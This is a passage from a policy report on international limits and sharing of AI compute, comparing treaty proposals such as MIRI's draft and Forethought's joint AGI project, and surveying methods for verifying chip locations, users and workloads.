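China has a less public reason to avoid discussing limits on compute. Any agreement to set them would begin with a count of chips, and an honest Chinese count might have to include several hundred thousand H100-equivalents of smuggled chips and the true output of Huawei's factories. China has good reason to keep both secret from the United States, which controls its chip supply.

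The United States also cannot easily win concessions by offering the chips it now permits. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to build up its own industry. Washington would probably have to offer better chips, which are the ones it most wants to withhold.

#### The case for access

Countries outside both camps can argue on moral grounds that they should have some say and some means to adapt, because AI will affect their workers, elections and security whoever builds it. The leaders would also give up little by helping them, as the 150,000 chips in the example above suggest. The practical argument is that a country with its own compute and a place in the talks would have more reason to support common rules and to report smugglers and unsafe projects on its territory.

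Donors have fair objections to giving away chips. Chips need power, cooling and engineers, and a ministry without any of these would do better with credits or a cheap subscription to a model. Free chips would also be tempting to resell. The American government already considers the risk of diversion high in Malaysia and Singapore, even though both have far more officials to check on data centres than most of the countries that would receive free chips.

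These countries would not automatically support a limit on the two leaders. Hosts such as Malaysia and the Emirates earn money from American and Chinese demand for compute and would lose business if that demand stopped growing. Countries with no data centres would first want to know how a limit treated newcomers, because a freeze at present levels would require more than 150 governments to give up the right to build their first AI computing hub.

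## Proposed treaties to limit or share compute

Governments have not yet negotiated limits on compute, but researchers have drafted fairly detailed treaties that would set them. One proposal would license the world's largest training runs, another would forbid them, and a third would move them into a project that several countries jointly own. Any of these would change what compute exporters may sell and to whom.

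### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two international institutions for frontier AI, meaning the models trained with the most compute. The first, an International AI Agency, would set standards for training and testing these models, monitor whether countries applied them, and spread access to the technology. It is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of rules and inspections meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Under the second, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not comply with the standards. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may not export nuclear material to a state that does not comply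 with the safeguards.

Belfield proposes overseeing large training runs without capping compute. A company would notify its government before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and might eventually have to submit a risk assessment that the government could reject. Independent testers would examine the model before release. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold.

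The United States and its allies would start the agreement, since they control most of the chip supply chain. Belfield thinks China would probably stay out, partly because of American export controls and partly because the allies fear espionage. A chip register could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, members could audit sellers at random and require security features in chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such proposals rely on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade".

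Refusing to sell a country new chips is a strong penalty because any chips it has stockpiled soon become outdated. Belfield wants to use this penalty against "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with lax rules. The paper names the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent having their access to chips depend on their AI rules. The United States has since given the Emirates easier access to chips, and so has already given up some of the leverage that the agreement would need. The published terms of that access cover customers, security and investment, but not how developers test their models.

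### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, expects AI developers to build machines they cannot control unless governments stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit AI training. Its aim is to delay, possibly for decades, the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

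| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Banned |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running these models but could not train bigger ones. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the state of the art because better algorithms would get more capability from the same compute.

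Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored data centre. This number follows from the training limits. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Sixteen chips would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

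Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared sites and register the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of their chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners could keep their chips. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because either would make a fixed limit less effective.

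The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and all parties would elect the other ten. A majority could tighten the limits against American or Chinese wishes. That is fairer to other countries, but it makes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, less likely to sign. But the two-member council must approve any surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. In the 15-member version, a majority could approve the inspection anyway.

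### Pooling the largest clusters

Sharing compute doesn't have to involve limits. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the European Union extended EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, in 2024 to set up "AI Factories" that offer European users training capacity. Users don't have to give up training elsewhere.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues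 that Intelsat is a better model than the more usual Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because the main uses of AGI are likely to be commercial rather than military or scientific.

The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them down. These kill switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds.

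The project would use more compute, at least at first. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead that would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. It accepts that AGI would come sooner as a result. The plan's safety therefore depends on the members choosing to use the lead for caution, which the voting rules don't require. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

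| | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and allies | United States and China | United States and about eight allies |
| What it limits or shares | Exports of the best chips | Training, chips and research | Frontier training, in one joint project |
| Threshold | Checks above 10²⁶ operations | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; registration above 16 H100s | No number |
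| Who decides | National regulators, with an international agency | United States and China, by consensus | Members, by share of investment |
| Outsiders | No large chip imports | No chip imports, but may rent | Rewards for stopping frontier training, otherwise no AI trade |
| Violators | Lose new chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Lose AI trade; founders can shut down project sites |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four, including the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above a set limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* (both 2025) set it at 10²⁷, which is 1,000 times the MIRI draft's limit. Grok 4 would be illegal under the two proposals with the lowest limits but could get a licence under the other two.

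### What a compute exporter would keep

Veldia, the invented host from earlier, has 90,000 chips. Its own users need 30,000, and the supplier state lets foreigners use 40,000. Suppose half of those 40,000 train frontier models and half run finished ones, much as OpenAI divided its compute in 2025.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work Veldia keeps | Inference and all approved training | Inference on existing models, small training runs | Inference and training below the frontier |
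| What it declares | Frontier training runs, large data centres, chip transfers | Every cluster above 16 H100s, every chip transfer | That it has stopped frontier training |
| What it gains | A steady supply of chips | Chips, and customers from countries that cannot buy them | Cheap access to models, a small shareholding |

The Secure Chips Agreement would burden Veldia the least. Veldia would need a regulator able to assess a frontier training run, which would be hard for a small country, though the agency could help. Compliance might reassure wary customers and so lower Veldia's sovereignty premium, but developers looking for a place with no rules would go elsewhere.

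Under the MIRI draft, Veldia's 20,000 chips for training frontier models could no longer be used for that purpose. If each chip rents for the roughly $14,000 a year that Tencent reportedly pays Oracle, about $280 million of annual revenue would be at risk. Veldia could rent the chips out for inference instead, but so could every other owner of training chips. If most developers divide their compute as OpenAI did, the supply available for inference would roughly double, and rents would fall everywhere.

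The ban on designing better chips would reduce the harm. If Veldia's chips stayed competitive for eight years instead of five, its hardware costs would fall from $1.28 to $0.98 per GPU-hour, even at its 18% cost of capital.

Veldia might also gain customers. Under the draft, chip sales between members would be approved by default. If the supplier state had limited foreign use of Veldia's chips to keep them from Chinese companies, it would have less reason to maintain that limit, and Veldia could export the work of 60,000 chips. But Chinese companies could also buy their own chips and might no longer need Veldia's. Companies from non-member countries would be more dependable customers because they could not import chips but could still rent monitored ones in member countries. Scher and colleagues say a stricter treaty could forbid such rentals too.

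In Forethought's project, all the official data centres would be in founding countries, so Veldia would get none. As a country in good standing, it would receive part of a 10% stake, half of which the project would divide equally among all such countries. With 180 of them, Veldia would get 0.028% of the project from that half. If the project were worth $1 trillion, that share would be worth about $280 million, or one year's rent on the 20,000 training chips.

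### The argument for a compute limit

The case for a limit like MIRI's has three premises:

1. AI that could cause a catastrophe takes a great deal of compute to train.
2. Governments can find that much compute.
3. The countries that hold most of it can be brought to agree.

If all three hold, governments could prevent such AI by limiting compute, without having to understand what each model can do. Scher and colleagues use compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

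#### Does dangerous AI need a lot of compute?

At present, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. But nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would need, and the amount falls every year as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls g-fold a year, the time it takes to fall by a factor F is

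t = ln(F) ÷ ln(g)

| Change | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A run that took 100,000 H100s takes 10,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| Matching Grok 4 takes only 10²⁴ operations | 5.7 years | 18 months |
| A run that took 100,000 H100s takes 16 | 8 years | 2.1 years |

A training run that the MIRI draft permits could match Grok 4, released in July 2025, by early 2027 on the fastest estimate and by about 2031 on the slowest. Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped draft the treaty, thinks any pause of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

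Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3 needs the memory of about 35 H100s, so the MIRI draft would require it to run at a declared site, but a smaller model would not need one. Scher and colleagues therefore want to keep anyone from training dangerous models in the first place. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a lot since, and Barnett warns that companies are racing to automate such research. If a model already in use can automate it, a limit on training would come too late, and governments would have to control inference as well.

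The premise is true of the largest models today, but it becomes less true every year. A limit on compute would delay AI development, and the length of the delay would depend mainly on whether governments could also slow research.

#### Can governments find the compute?

New chips are the easiest to track because nearly all the advanced ones still depend on TSMC, ASML and three memory makers. If inspectors followed each chip from the factory to a declared site, very few could go missing. Huawei's separate supply chain is the main gap, so tracking would work much better with China's cooperation.

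Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately hides them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner. That many could fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI's median estimate for compute smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill 66 such sites.

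A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, 10²⁵ in 12 days and 10²⁷ in just over three years. A low limit is therefore easier to break in secret, but it may still be safer, because a model that slightly exceeds 10²⁴ is probably no more dangerous than those already in use. The main concern is that hidden chips could train a dangerous model, and advances in distributed training, which splits one run between distant sites, make that more likely.

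Outsiders can reliably find a site with 10,000 H100s, which is 625 times the MIRI draft's cut-off of 16. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and owners' honesty, which might be enough within their own borders but would not easily convince a rival country that the limit was being kept.

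#### Can the main holders agree?

Over 80% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, so a treaty could start with just those two countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in January 2026 that they would like slower progress, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Deep distrust did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from accepting inspections of each other's nuclear sites.

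Taiwan makes most AI chips, but China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Neither government has yet proposed a limit on compute, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. A serious accident might also persuade leaders. But with each year of delay, dangerous AI needs less compute and more chips spread around the world. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, before anyone agrees to a limit. Barnett also recommends that governments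 steer small buyers towards renting chips in big data centres rather than owning them, which would suit large compute exporters.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Uranium enrichment and AI training both need scarce equipment, a lot of money and large plants, which gives inspectors something to look for. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods because they have fewer suppliers. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each civilian product that nuclear suppliers control because it could help make weapons, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. A country without nuclear weapons may run reactors if it lets the IAEA inspect them, and the MIRI draft would let a country run AI chips on similar terms.

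Unlike a kilogram of enriched uranium, a model's weights can be in many places at once, and anyone with a copy can make another in minutes. Even a developer that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy survived.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but the compute needed for a given model keeps falling. The IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on its standard inspection terms. Negotiators could not take that long over AI, because even a 3-fold annual improvement would reduce the compute needed about 1.6 million-fold in that time.

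Nuclear treaties had an advantage because everyone had already seen the danger. Governments still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and private companies own most of the hardware and earn money from it. Belfield hopes that tests of new models will settle the disagreement. They might, but a test can show that a model is dangerous only after someone has trained it.

The treaties also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea withdrew from it, yet the NPT is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single failure could be fatal, so their treaty would have to work better than the NPT has, probably with less time to prepare.

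### The case against a treaty

#### Lost benefits

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But it would stop general-purpose models and the chips that run them from improving much, so the world would lose whatever those advances might have contributed to medicine, science and growth. Countries that have just begun to build data centres would lose a growing market.

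Whether a treaty is worth decades of slower progress depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. At 10%, the delay could be justified. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would see mostly drawbacks, as would someone who expects better models to help solve the safety problems, which Anthropic hopes they will. Scher and colleagues answer that early versions of such models might be untrustworthy.

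#### Concentrated power

A government that knows where every large cluster is, approves training runs and keeps track of AI researchers has powerful tools for repression. The MIRI draft also puts two governments in charge of a technology that everyone uses. It considers remote locks that would let the two-member council disable other countries' chips. With such locks, China would join the states that could switch off Veldia's data centres.

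Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a controllable superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever built it, perhaps as few as one to ten people. This is a good argument if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would come long before the danger it was meant to prevent. Forethought's project would spread power among its founders but keep it from everyone else, and Forethought lists the abuse of centralised power among the project's risks.

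#### An advantage to violators

When everyone else has stopped, a secret project faces no competition. The more faithfully other countries keep the treaty, the more one violator gains.

Open violation could also be very fast, because the MIRI draft leaves the chips in place. At half of its peak speed, a site like Colossus 2, with 1.112 million H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days:

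5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1,112,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 450,000 seconds

Finke recommends that a country should be able to leave such a treaty after four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. However, a country that already has the chips could finish a large training run well before the notice expired. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning to years, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because the world would also lose the use of existing models.

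Finke also found that none of the earlier treaties examined states when its purpose has been achieved. Most specify only how a dissatisfied country may leave, as the United States did in 2002 when it left its missile defence treaty with Russia. Finke would set a limit for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. Developers who expected it to lapse would have a strong reason to stockpile chips and data.

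The MIRI draft would let members sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure, to stop work on superintelligence, even in a country that never signed. The United States or China could plausibly do this to Veldia, but neither could do it to the other without risking nuclear war. The threat is therefore weakest against the two countries with the most chips.

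## How an agreement on compute could be checked

A treaty that caps training or an export licence that excludes certain customers achieves little unless someone can find out where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. Inspectors can already count the chips in a building if the host and the operator let them in. Finding out what the chips compute is much harder, and the methods for doing so are still being designed and tested in laboratories.

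*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. The table includes some of these and several that would take longer.

| Question | Method | Readiness | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Chip registry | Exists in part | Which chips should be at a site | Whether they are there |
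| Where? | On-site inspection | In use | Which chips are there that day | Who uses them over the network |
| Where? | Signal delay | Prototype | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Which building it is in |
| Who? | Customer checks | In use | Who signs the contract and who owns that company | Who uses the chips later |
| Who? | Audit of rented capacity | On paper | How much compute each customer received | What the customer did with it |
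| What? | Electrical measurements | Prototype | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | What the model is for |
| What? | Checks on samples of recorded work | On paper | Whether recorded work follows the rules | Work missing from the record |
| What? | Operation counters on chips | On paper | How much computation took place | Its purpose |

### Where the chips are

A registry would give each chip a unique number and track the chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Sellers would report every transfer, operators would declare what they received, and inspectors would check the declarations against the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the accounts nuclear plants keep of their uranium.

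Parts of such a system already exist. Exporters file the details of each shipment with the US government. But these filings show what a customer has received over the years, and American rules don't generally require operators to keep an inventory of what is on site now. The exception is a small group of data centres that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

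Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. The inspector then checks a random sample. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n checks will find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of the 90,000 chips in Veldia, the invented host from earlier, are missing. An inspector who checks 60 serial numbers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 chips are missing, the inspector needs about 2,700 checks for the same chance. The MIRI draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be registered, so inspectors would have to look for losses of even fewer than 100 chips.

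Inspectors need to check more than serial numbers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 American indictment alleges that people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors about chips that had gone to China. Inspectors should therefore confirm that the machines work and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to watch the chips between visits and comparing the building with its design documents, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

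Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where a less labor-intensive check has found something odd. One such check is a video tour. Another is to pick a few serial numbers at random and ask the operator to send those chips back at short notice.

### How far away a chip could be

Signal delay allows a check from a distance:

1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number.
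2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 km of distance. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for running such checks over mobile networks, uses the same conversion.

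Suppose an operator in Veldia says a chip is on the straight line between landmarks A and B, 400 km from A and 600 km from B. The chip's fastest reply takes 5 milliseconds to reach A and 7 to reach B.

| Evidence | Where the chip must be | Greatest possible distance from the claimed site |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Within 500 km of A | 400 + 500 = 900 km |
| B alone | Within 700 km of B | 600 + 700 = 1,300 km |
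| A and B | Where the two circles overlap | about 326 km |

The overlap is shaped like a lens. Along the line between the landmarks, the chip can be at most 100 km from the claimed site. The lens is longer perpendicular to that line, with tips 380 km along the line from A and 325 km to either side, because √(500² − 380²) ≈ 325. Additional landmarks on either side of the line would shrink the overlap.

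The chip is probably much closer to the claimed site than 326 km, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. For the same reason, a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. To get a limit that holds for any kind of link, the verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

Such a rough answer is more useful when the landmark is far from the country to be ruled out. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so if a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds to a Singaporean landmark within 15 milliseconds, it is not in mainland China or Hainan. Almaty, in Kazakhstan, is only about 300 km from the Chinese border, so a response would have to reach a landmark there within about 3 milliseconds to rule out China.

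*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the principle on a rented GPU, using public measurement servers as landmarks. The delays ruled out 9 of 11 false locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 servers that replied gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, so a verifier also has to check the landmarks' locations.

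The several dozen landmark servers used to check chips' locations would cost under $1 million over several years, according to an estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The check need not reveal a chip's exact location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. But a chip that is being shipped or stored can't respond, and the result is only as reliable as the protection of the chip's secret key, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as the main security issue.

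### Who is using them

A forbidden customer can use a chip from another continent while the chip stays where it should be. Companies look for such customers through the "know your customer" checks that data centres are already expected to make under the November 2026 rule on remote access. The seller traces the customer's owners through company filings, compares the names with government lists and checks whether the stated use fits the customer's business.

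Avellar and Grunewald rate ownership checks as moderately effective and comparing the purchase with the customer's business as weak. The ownership checks they describe take place before a sale and don't monitor the buyer afterwards. Independent auditors could confirm that sellers had made the checks properly.

They also propose audits of how much capacity a cloud provider gives each customer, which nobody yet does for export controls. Such an audit could start by comparing the chip-hours available with those accounted for. Veldia's 90,000 chips provide 64.8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If rentals, the operator's own work, maintenance and idle time account for 62 million, the auditor would ask about the other 2.8 million, equal to almost 3,900 chips running all month. The gap might have an innocent explanation, but the auditor would know its size without having seen any customer's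 data.

### What they are computing

A chip draws electricity in different patterns during training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a verifier could use this difference to check an operator's declared workload. Kimpson attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a small model or trained one. A program learned the patterns of idling and inference, which the hypothetical operator had declared, without any examples of training. It then had to flag anything that didn't match those patterns.

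The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier programs that learned from labelled examples recognised training with 97% or 98% accuracy, but did much worse on some disguised training that was not among those examples.

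These are strong results for one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3. A data centre would produce many more false alarms. If each of Veldia's 90,000 chips set one off every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 10,000 an hour. They could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson's experiment did not test this.

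The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson omitted idling from the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without raising an alarm, so the verifier would have to supervise how the recording was made.

This kind of monitor would suit a treaty that restricted training but allowed inference. It would be less useful for the November rule, which exempts recommender systems, because Kimpson did not test whether electrical current can distinguish a recommender system from a language model.

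#### Checking a sample of the work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check past work while keeping most of it secret:

1. Optical splitters copy everything that passes through the cables between the data centre and the outside world.
2. A device computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal them.
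3. Months later, an auditor picks some of the fingerprints and asks the operator for the original data.
4. A secure facility confirms that the data match the fingerprints and checks whether the work followed the rules.

By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the recorded jobs break the rules, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Making sure the record is complete is harder, so the design covers every cable. Cankaya and colleagues have published the architecture of a demonstration device but have not built one. They expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

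A cryptographic proof would let an operator show that it had run a particular program without the verifier rerunning it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) examines which hardware could produce such proofs efficiently. It mentions proposals to observe training through network cards, but finds no published design that fingerprints a model's data as they pass through the cards.

Counters inside the chips would be the most natural way to enforce a limit on the number of operations, such as the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls them the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. Even if they worked, counters built into new chips would not cover the millions of chips already installed.

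### Evidence in several countries

Exported compute is harder to check than domestic compute, because the evidence is in several countries. At Nscale's planned site in Indonesia, where Tencent wants to rent 6,000 chips, it would be divided as follows:

| Party | What it knows or can inspect | Who can most easily compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, the host | Customs records, electricity supply, the building | Nobody outside Indonesia |
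| Nscale, the operator | Serial numbers, contracts, records of chip use | Britain, and Indonesia on site |
| Tencent, the customer | Its programs, data and models | China |
| Nvidia, the chip supplier | Sales records, technical means of identifying its chips | United States |

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training, and the United States suspected Tencent of breaking the limit at this site. Indonesia could confirm that the machines were busy, and Nscale could confirm that Tencent was using them, but Tencent would have the best evidence of what they were computing. If Tencent refused to provide it, inspectors could try to measure the current. They would need Indonesia's permission to enter and Nscale's help to install the probes, although neither Indonesia nor Britain, where Nscale is based, had negotiated the treaty.

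A treaty could solve part of this by requiring host countries to join before they receive chips. Hosts with data embassies would need special terms, because they have promised foreign customers not to inspect the machines that a verifier would want to see.

### The operator as record-keeper

Operators already hold much of the evidence because they need it to bill customers and keep the machines working. In 2024, Lennart Heim and other researchers proposed that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries. The providers would keep records of large customers, check what those customers declare, and cut off any that break the rules.

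Governments also lack the staff to do all the checking themselves. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap in its resources. They want exporters and accredited private auditors to share the work, although BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

Billing records can settle some questions without anyone looking at a customer's code. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Even at peak speed, they could perform no more than

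5,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations

The customer therefore can't have used those chips alone for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield's proposal would require notice. But the same bill could not rule out a run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Large developers rent from several operators, so someone would have to add up the records from all of them.

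#### Privacy and trade secrets

A list of who rented how many chips, and when, is sensitive even without the customers' data. A rival could learn from it that a developer had started training its next model, and a foreign government could learn which local companies were working on AI. Detailed electrical measurements might reveal more. The risk is greatest when the operator also competes with its customer, as Google does with Anthropic.

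Reporting only large customers' totals would spare hospitals and small businesses and still be enough to check training size. If a verifier needs to see the work itself, a secure facility of the kind Cankaya and colleagues describe would expose less than giving inspectors a login. But both sides would have to trust the facility, and somebody would have to decide where to put it.

#### Trusting a foreign company

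Neither China nor the United States would trust the other's cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Alibaba, to report whether developers in their own country were keeping a treaty. Third countries have a similar problem. About half of the investment in data centres abroad is in ones run by American companies, so much of the evidence about other countries' AI would come from companies that take orders from the US government. Any operator also has a financial reason not to report a good customer.

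Operators' records are more convincing under export controls, because the supplier state can punish a dishonest operator by refusing it new chips. Rival powers would need evidence they could collect or test themselves. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for use between rivals, so that it would not depend on any processor both sides had to trust.

American lawmakers have proposed a milder version for cloud providers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would make it easier for willing providers to share suspicions, but an absence of reports would not show an absence of misuse.

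### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development (the use of AI to build better AI) when necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

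The signatories argued that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that companies and countries would therefore have to slow down together, and each would need to verify that the others were doing so. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work on verification tools under the government's leadership.

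The request matters because it comes from people whose own work the tools would slow, and from companies that own or rent much of the hardware to be checked. These companies could let researchers test electrical monitoring on a real cluster without waiting for a treaty. The published experiments are much smaller. Kimpson, of the University of Melbourne and the research programme MATS, used a single GPU hosted by the company Amodo Design.

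### The Chip Security Act

Congress is closer to acting on chip location than on the other two questions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to help prove that advanced AI chips have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

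The bill has become more flexible. In August 2025, the text in House Rules Committee (2025) would have required every exported chip to have a mechanism that permitted location checks. By June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the Secretary of Commerce several options:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips under its control;
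- location checks using signals to a landmark server;
- any other method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

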